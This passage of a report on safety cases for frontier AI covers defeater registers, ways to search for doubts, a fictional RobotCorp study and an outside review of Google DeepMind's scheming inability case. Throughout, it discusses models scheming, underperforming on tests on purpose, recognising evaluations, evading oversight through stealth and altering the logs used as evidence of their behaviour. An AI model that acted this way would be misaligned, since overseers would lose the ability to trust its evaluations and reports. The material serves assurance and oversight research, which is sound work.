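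D1 is hard to refute as worded, because attackers have gone unnoticed for long periods. The developer would first have to narrow it to a claim about the monitoring in question, such as that it would miss some novel attacks for weeks. Barrett and colleagues imagine monitoring that combines an automated search of criminals' chat groups with intelligence shared between companies' security centres. If the two together had caught every novel attack of recent years within a day, that would be good evidence against the narrower D1, though it wouldn't prove that future attacks would be caught as quickly.

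If the investigation sustains D1, the developer has to change something, for example by improving the monitoring, or by admitting that detection can take three weeks and claiming a total of 27 days. The longer total would also require new evidence for the neighbouring claim that an attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage, because that claim covers only 7 days. Barrett and colleagues say that the case has failed if the doubt is significant and the developer can neither remove nor reduce it.

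Once the problem is fixed, the developer can mark D1 as addressed. Clarissa/ASCE then treats the defeater and its subcase as a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding a note on the original problem and the solution, because an old objection can be hard to understand next to an argument that no longer has the fault. The developer can also rewrite the subcase to show that D1 is false of the revised argument. This is more work, but it gives later reviewers something they can check.

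Acceptance is different because nothing has to change. Barrett and colleagues suppose that the monitoring would eventually find every novel attack, and that the only remaining doubt is whether it would do so within a day. If the developer accepts this doubt, the rules count D1 as false, even though nobody has shown this and somebody may have shown that D1 is true. The argument above D1 then looks exactly as it would if the developer had refuted D1. The top-level claim changes from unsupported to true, although the monitoring is no faster than before.

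Only the written justification therefore separates a reasonable acceptance from an evasion. Bloomfield and colleagues require it to explain why the risk is tolerable, considering both likelihood and impact. The rules don't assess the explanation, so a poor one restores the top-level claim just as well as a good one. Anyone who reports that the claim is true should also report the accepted doubts.

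The rules also have a small gap. They count an accepted defeater as false if it has no subcase, but Bloomfield and colleagues let developers accept defeaters they have found to be true, which would normally have a subcase. A developer who accepts such a defeater should keep the subcase, because it best describes what they are accepting.

### What to put in a defeater register

A large safety case may have dozens of defeaters scattered across a diagram, so listing them in a register is useful. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a card for each defeater that records, among other things, the nodes it affects, a short description and its source. The source shows whether the doubt comes from a real event, such as an incident recorded in an AI incident database, or is hypothetical.

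*Defeater Cards* also suggests judging a defeater's severity roughly by its effects on other nodes. This could mislead under the rules of Assurance 2.0, where an open defeater makes every claim above it unsupported. A doubt about a piece of evidence at the bottom therefore affects more nodes than a doubt about a claim near the top. Asking what would happen to the conclusion if the defeater were true is more informative. But the number of nodes affected does matter when many parts of a case share a weakness. For example, the suspicion that a model underperforms on purpose affects every capability test.

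A usable register needs at least seven fields. The table fills them in for D1 and D2, with invented details.

| Field | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Node attacked | Evidence that monitoring detects novel attacks within 1 day | Side-claim that the shutdown drill represents real conditions |
| Claim | Novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks | Managers under pressure have not followed shutdown protocols |
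| Status | Open | Open |
| Severity | High: three weeks' detection would turn 7 days into 27 | High: the model might stay online indefinitely |
| Evidence that would settle it | How quickly this monitoring caught past novel attacks | What managers did when a shutdown would have cost money |
| Owner | Head of security monitoring | A reviewer who doesn't report to those managers |
| Outcome | None yet | None yet |

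A defeater's status should be recorded as open, refuted, sustained, addressed or residual. Bloomfield and colleagues call a whole argument closed when it is complete and every defeater in it has been refuted or accepted. An open or sustained defeater prevents this, but an addressed one doesn't, because by then it is only a comment.

The evidence that would settle a doubt is best written down before anyone looks for it, because a team that wants to refute a defeater may otherwise lower its standards when the results come in. The owner is the person who has to get an answer. The outcome records any resulting change to the argument, the system or the decision. If a long register shows no changes, either the first draft of the case was unusually good or nobody took the doubts seriously.

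Developers should keep refuted defeaters in the register as well. Later developers and reviewers are likely to think of the same doubts, and the old subcase will save them from starting again. A refutation can also stop being valid. If the developer refuted D1 by pointing to round-the-clock monitoring and then cut the night shift, D1 would be open again, but nobody would notice unless the entry were still in the register.

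Some people think reviewers should judge the finished argument independently of its developers, without seeing the old doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague, Shankar, who says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". Clarissa/ASCE can hide or show the defeaters, so reviewers could read the case first without the developer's defeaters and then with them. Any serious doubt they found that the developer had missed would be evidence about how well the developer had searched.

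### A register for a fictional robotics firm

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues compiled a register of this kind for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The team worked for 12 weeks, with its members playing the safety experts and the decision-maker. They concentrated on scheming, which they define as intentionally and covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with the company's intentions.

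The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products. RobotCorp borrowed part of its argument from a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its own use of the model, and that part came with objections that outside reviewers had already raised.

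The register lists 18 defeaters, with the category, target, status and severity of each. Control defeaters concern RobotCorp's oversight of the agent. Inability defeaters concern the borrowed argument that the agent is not capable enough to scheme successfully. Structural defeaters concern matters such as the wording of the top-level claim.

| Category | Low | Moderate | High | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
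| Control | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Inability | 0 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Structural | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 18 |

The "other" entry is the objection that comparing an AI with a human may understate the risk. The team rated it structural for the inability argument but less serious for the case as a whole.

Only one of the 18 defeaters has been resolved. It challenged the assumption that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI, and the team dropped that assumption. The other 17 are unresolved and have six different labels, including "open", "acknowledged, unresolved" and "addressed, unresolved". The last label is confusing because in Assurance 2.0 an addressed defeater is one that the developer has dealt with. The register contains no refuted or accepted defeaters. It also has no columns for the owner or for the evidence that would settle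 each doubt, though some of the severity ratings indicate whether a solution is possible.

Two of the six high-severity defeaters are about oversight: the agent might act faster than people can respond, and separate safeguards might share a weakness. Three are about the inability tests: the model might recognise that it is being tested, two important claims depend on the same kind of test, and tools and memory might make the deployed agent more capable than the model the testers examined. The sixth is that working with the agent might change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The team says that more evidence or better arguments cannot solve this one, so it is a likely candidate for a residual doubt.

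The team also listed ten defeaters that bear on oversight, several of them inherited from the outside review, and recorded what became of each:

- It cancelled four because they attacked the assumption that human reviewers can outdo the agent, which RobotCorp no longer makes.
- It deferred three about timing and answered them separately.
- It left one, about tests that underestimate the agent, to the inability argument.
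- It partly cancelled one, about whether the software requirements are themselves correct.
- It considered one discharged, because the robots' physical safety controls should stop a software fault from hurting anyone.

The four cancelled defeaters are closer to addressed than refuted, because the team changed the argument and did not show that the critics were wrong. That is a good response, but the case now depends on the new argument, which has the open defeater about shared weaknesses. It is more doubtful that the discharged defeater should count as discharged. The team had not yet gathered evidence for the new controls, so under the three-valued rules the claim that they work is unsupported and cannot refute anything. The team also assigned parts of the timing and requirements problems to residual risk, but did no residual-risk analysis because the case was too immature. Nobody has given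 reasons for accepting these doubts, so they are still open.

The register is incomplete too. The team divides the permitted 1 in 10,000 equally between harms that involve human malice and harms that don't:

1/20,000 + 1/20,000 = 1/10,000.

This works only if every possible harm belongs to one of the two branches. The safety case includes a defeater on this point because nobody has tested the sorting rule on harms with mixed causes. The register leaves that defeater out. A tool that generated the register from the diagram would prevent such omissions.

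The team plans to delete the inability argument from future versions of the case, which would also remove all 11 inability defeaters. Under the three-valued rules, this would improve the case, because a claim that needs all its subclaims cannot be true while one of them is unsupported. It would also make the register much shorter without answering any of the objections. RobotCorp should keep the deleted entries in case someone later proposes the same argument.

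The 17 unresolved defeaters left the top-level claim unsupported, and the team acknowledged this. It had begun by asking whether RobotCorp could use the agent throughout the company. It then narrowed the question to the product development team, and finally switched to the less risky question of whether to keep paying for better controls and more evidence. This was a role-play that included one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, and RobotCorp had no customers waiting and no revenue to lose. The exercise therefore cannot show that a real company would respond to its register in the same way.

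## How developers look for defeaters

A register can list only the doubts that somebody has thought of. The RobotCorp team took several of its defeaters from reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, but a developer with a new kind of system may have no earlier review to draw on and so have to organise its own search.

### Four stages, from the authors to outsiders

In 2025 Barrett and colleagues proposed a procedure in which each new group of critics is further removed from the people who wrote the argument. The table applies this procedure to the seven-day plan for taking a model offline. The findings in the table are invented.

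| Stage | Who does the work | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | The company assembles a team that includes at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and frontier AI experts | Nothing yet |
| 1. Within the team | The authors hold regular sessions in which they attack their own argument | A report of an attack could wait a day before anyone starts the revision |
| 2. Within the company | Appointed challengers, who know the subject but did not help to build the case | The shutdown drill took place on a quiet day, and the managers knew about it beforehand |
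| 3. Outside the company | Testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers | Other companies' monitoring missed novel attacks for weeks |

The team revises the safety case after each round of criticism. Leaving outside reviewers until last makes sense when they have little time, because the team can first remove the obvious mistakes itself. But nobody challenges the final revision. If outside reviewers show that the monitoring is too slow and the developer buys a better system, no outsider has examined the new system. A developer should therefore send any substantial revision back to the reviewers.

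Doubts that the team cannot readily fix go forward as candidates for residual doubt.

The evidence for outside review is mostly anecdotal. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system, which found that the system might launch by accident. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. The case shows that outsiders can find serious faults, but we can't estimate how often they do from one success, especially since people rarely talk about reviews that found nothing.

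### Techniques for finding doubts

In a pre-mortem, the team supposes that its safety case has failed and asks for the most likely reason. For the seven-day plan, the team might suppose that criminals used the model for a new kind of attack and that the model stayed online for a month. One engineer suggests that the first report arrived on a Friday evening and sat in a general inbox until Monday, which challenges the claim of one-day detection. Another suggests that the person on duty knew about the attack but had no authority to switch the model off, which challenges the claim of one-day shutdown. A pre-mortem takes an hour or two and makes it easier to criticise a colleague's work, because everyone has agreed to assume it failed. But people mostly suggest failures that are easy to imagine.

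A checklist can remind developers of other defeaters. Barrett and colleagues offer one for cyber inability arguments, with 19 questions in four groups. The table gives one question from each group. The hospital example is invented, and the other examples are adapted from theirs.

| Group | Questions | One of the questions | What it might turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning | 4 | Do the key terms keep the same meaning throughout? | "Uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than further down |
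| Uncertainty about the future | 6 | Might attackers have capabilities that nobody has accounted for? | A well-funded attacker combines the model with secret AI tools of its own |
| Completeness | 3 | Do the assumptions of separate safety cases fit together? | The developer plans to switch the model off at once, but a hospital relies on its always being available |
| Cognitive biases | 6 | Has the team looked for evidence against its own claim? | The team's test is harder than the real task, so failing it shows little |

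The questions vary in quality. A reviewer can see from the question about key terms exactly what to look for. Another question is whether the team has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, and any team can answer yes without examining anything. A team could tick all 19 boxes and learn nothing, so it would do better to write down, under each question, what it examined and what it found.

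In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues suggest a more mechanical search, modelled on the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) that engineers use for chemical plants. The engineers apply each of a fixed set of words, such as "late", "part of" and "other than", to every part of the plant. Reviewers could do the same to every claim, assumption and item of evidence in a safety case. For example, applying "late" to the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day leads to D1, the objection that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks. Applying "part of" raises the possibility that the monitoring covers only companies that share their data. The method is tedious, but it makes reviewers look at steps that nobody finds suspicious.

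All these techniques produce separate doubts, and a safety case can fail because of several small doubts that nobody has put together. Writing a counter-case helps with this. Suppose one reviewer thinks that detection might take half a day longer than planned, another thinks the same about the revision, and a third about the shutdown. Each delay looks minor. Someone who sets out to argue that the model would stay online for more than 7 days will add them up:

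1.5 + 5.5 + 1.5 = 8.5 days.

Feakins and colleagues report that an influential paper on AI safety cases by Clymer and colleagues recommended that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a good reason not to rely on a risk case alone, but a weaker reason not to use a counter-case to test a safety case that the developer still has to defend.

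Reviewers can also set the argument aside and begin with a harm. They write down the steps by which it could come about, then ask which claim in the safety case rules out or interrupts each step. For a novel cyberattack, the steps might be these:

1. A criminal uses the model to devise the attack.
2. The attack succeeds.
3. The victim notices.
4. The victim tells somebody.
5. The news reaches the developer.
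6. The developer takes the model offline.

The seven-day plan depends on step 4, but a company that has lost its customers' data may prefer to keep quiet. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues includes the defeater that serious attacks may go undisclosed. The RobotCorp team found that an attack on the assurance infrastructure may also be a route to harm. For example, a coding agent might alter the logs that the company uses as evidence of the agent's good behaviour.

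Tracing pathways is similar to the hazard analysis that safety engineers already do. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) note that some published "defeaters" are simply failure conditions, such as a loss of power. They ask whether searching for defeaters is supposed to supplement safety analysis or replace it, and how much value it adds for its cost. A developer with a thorough hazard analysis may need to concentrate the search on the argument, since other people are already looking for faults in the system, but few frontier AI developers can assume that their analysis is thorough.

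Finally, the RobotCorp study treats a decision-maker's unease as a prompt for a more directed search. Suppose a manager finds it suspicious that 1 + 5 + 1 days comes to exactly 7. She asks where the 5 days for revision came from and learns that someone chose the figure to make the total fit. She now has a specific defeater against a stage of the plan that previously had none. If she had found good evidence for the 5 days, she would have recorded her worry as resolved.

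The study lists questions for a search for defeaters, including whether the team has left out awkward facts or played down an expert's dissent, and whether the argument is coherent only because someone has narrowed the boundary of the system. A manager's lack of unease is not evidence of safety, because a polished document can reassure its readers whether or not the argument is sound. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-generated documents will look coherent when nobody understands them.

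### Searching with language models

Language models can produce objections in seconds, so several researchers have tried using them to find defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reports an early test on two existing safety cases. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a study that also involved working engineers. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) compared the lists of defeaters that two models produced for the same project.

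| Study | Task | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gohar and Lutz | GPT-3.5 looked for 123 defeaters that people had already identified | More than half matched fully and more than a third partly; the model missed 17 | Not counted |
| Viger | GPT-4 generated 171 defeaters for reviewers to assess; separately, eight practitioners used the method | About 52% were specific in every part; practitioners adopted about 32% of those they received | About 5% were beyond repair |
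| Bloomfield | ChatGPT and Gemini Pro each listed defeaters for one project report | The lists overlapped, but neither had the defeater that Bloomfield judged most important | Not counted |

Gohar and Lutz used the safety case for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, and part of a safety case about a drone's battery. They gave the model one claim at a time, with no examples and no other information about the system. The model did surprisingly well, and for the drone it suggested five plausible defeaters that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging something, such as birds, which do attack drones.

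The model was worst at finding defeaters for unstated assumptions. In the accelerator case, engineers had asked whether a certain 10 MHz signal was the right one to monitor, but the model did not identify this possible problem. This weakness is worrying for frontier AI, where many of the most serious defeaters undermine side-claims that the developer never wrote down.

A hit rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a model that lists 50 objections to every claim will probably match most of the known ones. Gohar and Lutz mention that some of the model's suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters due to budget constraints, but they do not say how many.

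Viger's results show why false alarms are hard to count. Reviewers found that only about 5% of the generated defeaters were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair, but the practitioners left out about 68% of the defeaters they received. Some of the omitted defeaters may have been true but trivial, and others may have repeated doubts already in the case. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on whether the count includes only irrelevant or incoherent defeaters or every defeater the practitioners left out.

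More encouragingly, people and the model each found defeaters the other missed, about 23% for the people and 30% for the model. Viger therefore recommends using models in addition to a manual search, and says practitioners found them especially useful as a check after a first pass.

Viger also argues that mistakes in this task are fairly harmless, because an invented objection leads at worst to too much caution, while wrongly asserting that a car is safe creates false confidence. But reviewers have limited time. Suppose a model raises 300 doubts and each takes 20 minutes to assess. If 32% are worth adding, reviewers spend 68 of the 100 hours on the rest. Bloomfield warns that long lists can obscure the key issues and displace thinking. A tired reviewer might then dismiss a real defeater along with the weak ones, which would also create false confidence.

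A long list of defeaters can also impress readers who don't look at it closely. *Defeater Cards* warns that poor documentation lets developers game audits and project false confidence. A developer could fill a register with weak objections, refute them all and cite the total. For this reason, *Defeater Cards* recommends recording how each defeater was found, who contributed to it and the reason for any dismissal.

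Could software sort the good defeaters from the bad? Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried this with the data from Viger's project. Two reviewers had marked each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. For 75 defeaters about a car's cruise control, they gave the same mark for "why" 56% of the time. But both gave the top mark to about two-thirds of the defeaters or more, so chance alone would have made them agree about 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

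κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

Across two safety cases and three kinds of mark, the highest kappa was 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Gohar and Lutz reported a kappa of 0.81, but their reviewers had the easier task of deciding whether the model's defeater matched one on a list. Reviewers apparently agree more about whether two defeaters are the same than about whether a defeater is any good.

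Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier on defeaters that the reviewers had mostly agreed about, then tested it on disputed ones. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1) and conclude that their method is more objective than people are. However, the score seems to count a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer. The classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with one reviewer at a time. It also gave the top mark to nearly every defeater, including 47 of 50 for "what" in the accelerator case, so it would not save reviewers much work.

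Graydon and Lehman are sceptical of the whole approach. They surveyed 14 works on language models and safety arguments, six of which proposed using models to generate defeaters, and concluded that the studies had not demonstrated efficacy. Their reasons include the following:

- The test cases came from papers that predate the models' training cut-offs, so a model might have been repeating what it had read.
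- The examples were small compared with real safety cases.
- Supervising a model is a different task from finding defeaters oneself, and nobody had measured how well people do it.

They suggest comparing models with a checklist, which would be cheaper. If a model has learned common patterns of defeater from its training data, engineers could list the same patterns themselves.

These are good objections to the evidence, but they don't show that models are bad at the task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also far behind the models of late 2026, so the hit rates in the table are poor estimates of what a current model would find. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes automated searches as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. For now, it is reasonable to use a model to suggest doubts, but not to conclude that there are none because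 the model didn't find any.

### Do opposite biases cancel out?

Barrett and colleagues' comparison with a trial depends on the opposite biases of developers and challengers cancelling out, or at least correcting each other. That requires the two sides to be roughly equal in strength, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

Developers know much more about their systems than their challengers do. Suppose a team tried five sets of vulnerability-finding exercises and cited only the set on which the model did worst. An outside reviewer who sees only the safety case would not know to ask about the other four. Many courts address this problem by making the prosecution disclose its evidence, but comparing a safety case to a trial does not give reviewers the same right.

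One reply is that the developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers can cite what they don't know as a defeater, for example that the developer has not shown that it reported every set of exercises. This works if the decision-maker takes that burden seriously. Another reply is that the stages complement each other, since challengers inside the company have better access and those outside have more independence. That helps, but it still depends on someone with access being willing to embarrass their employer.

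Developers also have more resources than outside critics. A developer can put a large team on a safety case for months, while an independent researcher may have a few evenings. Attacking an argument is easier than building one, though, because a critic needs to find only one bad step. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a single open defeater leaves the top-level claim unsupported. A critic can raise a doubt in a moment, but a developer may be able to dismiss it as quickly. Showing that the doubt is correct can require weeks of testing, which developers are better equipped to do.

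The hardest problem is that both sides may overlook the same thing, because having different motives doesn't give critics different knowledge. If no researcher has yet discovered how to get a certain capability out of a model, the developer's engineers and their most hostile critic will both miss it. The best response is to choose critics with different backgrounds as well as different motives, which is one reason for the mixed team at stage 0. For example, someone from the nuclear industry might ask about shutdown authority when AI researchers have focused only on test scores.

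Bloomfield found that a second language model gave him a useful second opinion when looking for defeaters. Gemini, for example, listed several about the safety argument itself, while ChatGPT listed others about tools that give their users false confidence. But he warns that models with similar training data do not provide independent samples. Two models from the same family would presumably be even less independent. There is a further problem if a developer asks a model to find defeaters in the argument that this same model is not scheming, because if the argument is wrong, the developer is relying on a scheming model to find them.

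The trial analogy therefore supports appointing challengers, but not the claim that biases cancel. Even if they did, a decision-maker should examine each doubt a pessimist raises and ask what evidence would settle it, rather than average the pessimist's opinion with an optimist's. Biased critics can be very useful for this, because a doubt can be correct whatever the motives of the person who raised it.

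### When to stop looking

No one can show that a list of defeaters is complete. Goodenough and colleagues advise developers to stop when no further doubt seems credible, but this leaves open how a team can tell that it hasn't just run out of ideas.

Bloomfield experimented with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and release them, then see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ defeaters, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

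N = (n₁ × n₂) / m.

Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70 defeaters from two lists of about 40 each. If each list had exactly 40, about 23 defeaters would be on both, since 40 × 40 / 23 ≈ 70. The two searches would then have found 40 + 40 − 23 = 57 different defeaters, leaving about 13 to find.

Bloomfield calls this speculative and says the numbers are not meaningful. The main problem is that the formula requires independent searches. Suppose there are another 30 defeaters that neither model could find because nothing in its training data suggests them. The two lists, their overlap and the estimate of 70 would stay the same. But 43 defeaters would remain unfound, not 13, because the method only estimates how many defeaters the models could find.

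A team could instead plant flaws in the safety case and see how many the reviewers notice. The RobotCorp study proposes a similar test for decision-makers, who would have to deal with plausible but flawed AI-generated work. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted flaws, they have probably found about 80% of the real flaws of the same kind. This is a useful check on their diligence, but somebody had to think of the planted flaws, so the result doesn't show whether the case has flaws that nobody can think of.

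Coverage is easier to measure. Applying 7 HAZOP-style guide words to each of 60 nodes in a case gives 420 questions, which a team can finish. The team will then know that it has checked every part of the written argument, but it may still have missed something that the argument leaves out.

None of these rules works alone, but together they suggest a reasonable standard. For a particular decision, developers can stop searching for defeaters when they have covered the whole argument and new critics with proper access and different backgrounds have found nothing that would change the decision. New critics matter because a group that finds nothing in its third session may only be tired. The standard should be higher for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model for anyone to download.

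Developers who stop looking for defeaters for one decision may need to resume later. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording what should cause someone to re-examine an unresolved or changing defeater. For D1, the trigger might be any new attack that takes more than a day to detect.

### How older industries challenge their safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers start their safety cases too late and finish them too early, compared with older safety-critical industries. They say developers argue mostly about finished models and pay too little attention to what happens after release. Bowen and colleagues, for example, interpreted British military standards as requiring one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that military engineers keep re-evaluating a system until they decommission it.

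Starting late limits what a critic can achieve. Suppose someone objects that a model can provide too much information about chemical weapons. Before training, the developer can try to remove the relevant material from the data. Just before release, it has to rely on safeguards, retrain the model at great expense or withhold it, which gives it a much stronger motive to reject the objection.

Feakins and colleagues write about hazards rather than defeaters, but several of their criticisms concern how well outsiders can challenge a case:

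- In the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues, evidence directly supports the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. A critic therefore has no stated reasoning to attack.
- Some researchers propose separate safety cases for separate parts of development, such as the first phase of training. Critics of each part may then miss problems that arise from the way the parts interact.
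- Older industries keep hazard logs and can assign someone to deal with each unacceptable hazard. They also have standards that help to settle which hazards count. In frontier AI, it is unclear who decides this.

The critique rests on published papers and sketches of safety cases, so it is better evidence about what researchers propose than about what companies do internally. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that the testing in this literature is rigorous, and that many quantitative methods from older industries may not work for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. Older industries also do not always apply their own methods properly, as the Nimrod's "paper safety" showed. But the point about timing still holds. The procedure of Barrett and colleagues does not require a finished model, so a team could hold its first pre-mortem before training begins, when it is still easy to act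 on the answers.

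## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its outside review

The argument that RobotCorp borrowed comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in May 2025. The argument is that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming. Nearly a year later, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed it from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. We can compare the doubts that a developer raised about its own case with those that outsiders added.

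### The argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The case concerns a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. It relies on two capabilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, together with the ability to act on that knowledge and look for more. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the argument runs as follows:

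1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The first premise is that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and the second is that at least one of the two is absent. It follows that severe harm does not occur. The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise.

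Google DeepMind supports the stealth half of premise 1 by comparing the model with an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under oversight at least as good would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. It supports the awareness half by appealing to expert opinion. Premise 2 relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly overall on both sets.

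The "or" in premise 2 gives the argument some redundancy. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and, independently, a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. The chance that it has both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But if either capability were enough for severe harm, the relevant chance would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that a model needs both.

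Deliberate underperformance would remove most of this redundancy. If there is also a 5% chance that the model has both capabilities and hid them in every test, the chance that it has both rises from 1% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two sets of tests with a shared weakness provide less assurance than they seem to.

### The doubts that Google DeepMind named itself

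Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters for the argument and mark 10 of them as doubts that Google DeepMind had already noted. Five of these 10 concern the comparison between a model and an employee:

- The model might have some other superhuman skill, such as coding, that human reviewers cannot follow.
- It might act faster than people can.
- It might have more opportunities to cause harm than a person has.
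- Oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people, especially if the AI produces large amounts of code.
- Economic pressure might lead the developer to weaken oversight.

The other five concern the tests. The stealth tests and the awareness tests may each be too hard or too specific to show what the model could do elsewhere. Results in both sets could be misleading if the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability or the model underperformed on purpose. Finally, the human scores used for comparison are few and noisy.

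Google DeepMind calls its doubts important but expects the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers take this to mean that the company accepted the doubts as residual risks, though it neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, such doubts are still open, so the top-level claim was already unsupported before the outside review.

That verdict is too harsh on Google DeepMind, because a company that had published the same argument without the objections to it would at first have scored better. The reviewers themselves praise the paper for being unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters.

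### How the review worked

Six people each gave the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, but some had never worked on a safety case before. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before they started, and could comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues describe these steps:

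1. The team studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each member read the case alone and wrote down concerns.
3. The team examined the scope of the case, the decision it was meant to support, its structure and its logic.
4. It built a model of the system that the case was about.
5. It brainstormed routes to severe harm and developed four of them.
6. Members worked in parallel to weigh the evidence and challenge the theory behind the argument.
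7. The team brainstormed counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

At the end, the reviewers went back to their notes from step 2. Taken together, the notes already contained many of their eventual objections, and the more experienced reviewers had spotted more of the problems immediately. An expert's first reading may therefore be quite useful for the effort it takes, although the team can't say how many of the objections a single expert would have found.

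The notes also contained a few doubts that nobody had followed up. One was that the case addresses whether the model can scheme but not whether it tends to, and another was that the case treats each capability as all or nothing. A third, which deserved much more attention, was that Google DeepMind presents an inability argument but relies on human oversight, which suggests a control argument.

The third doubt matters in practice because the stealth a model would need to cause harm depends on how good the safeguards are, which is not so in a true inability argument. If the company halved its reviewing staff, less stealth might be enough, and the case could fail even if the model stayed the same. Anyone who relies on the case therefore needs to monitor the oversight as well as the model's test scores.

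### What the main objections do to the argument

An objection can refute a premise, weaken an inference or show that the scope is unclear. The table lists verdicts on the main objections in the review.

| Objection | Effect on the case | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of "severe harm" | Leaves the scope unclear | A stated threshold |
| Unclear meaning of "internal deployment" | Leaves the scope unclear | A list of the teams, tasks and permissions covered |
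| No model of the whole system | Weakens the inference from the tests to the deployed system | Tests of the deployed system, or a narrower claim |
| No published hazard analysis | Weakens the inference that every route to harm needs both capabilities | A list of hazards and an argument that it is complete |
| Thin evidence about human oversight | Leaves a premise unsupported | Data on how well the oversight works |
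| CrowdStrike | Refutes a premise if it covers accidents, otherwise weakens an inference | A narrower claim, with evidence about deliberate harm |
| Knight Capital | Nothing, at the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm | No answer needed unless the threshold is lower |

In a related paper, Google DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and says that society should decide exactly where the threshold lies. That is a reasonable view about who should decide, but the claim is too vague to assess until someone does. Barrett and colleagues therefore chose their own threshold: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The missing definition is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

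"Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products with billions of users. This objection also concerns scope, but it affects the rest of the argument because the wider reading requires adequate oversight in every team that uses the model. The reviewers conclude that the case calls for very rigorous engineering, partly because so many systems might be exposed. They think exposure would be substantial on the narrower reading too, though they argue this in less detail.

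The lack of a system model is a more serious problem. The tests mainly examined the language model in isolation, but employees would use it with tools, memory and other software. The reviewers drew their own model of such a system, with 11 components, and found that the tests covered only one, the language model. This gap is an undercutting defeater because good evidence about one component doesn't establish what all 11 can do together.

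The reviewers object to premise 1, arguing that a model with no situational awareness could still cause severe harm if its deployment supplied the information it needed. Google DeepMind could reply that a model which receives and uses such information does have situational awareness. This reply would defend premise 1 but weaken premise 2, because tests of the model in isolation would not detect awareness that depends on information from its deployment.

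A hazard analysis matters because premise 1 covers every route to severe harm. Google DeepMind discusses three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. It doesn't argue that this list is complete, and the reviewers found no structured record of causes and consequences. They acknowledge that the company may have such documents but not have published them, so the objection is a good one against the published case but weaker evidence about what the company does in private.

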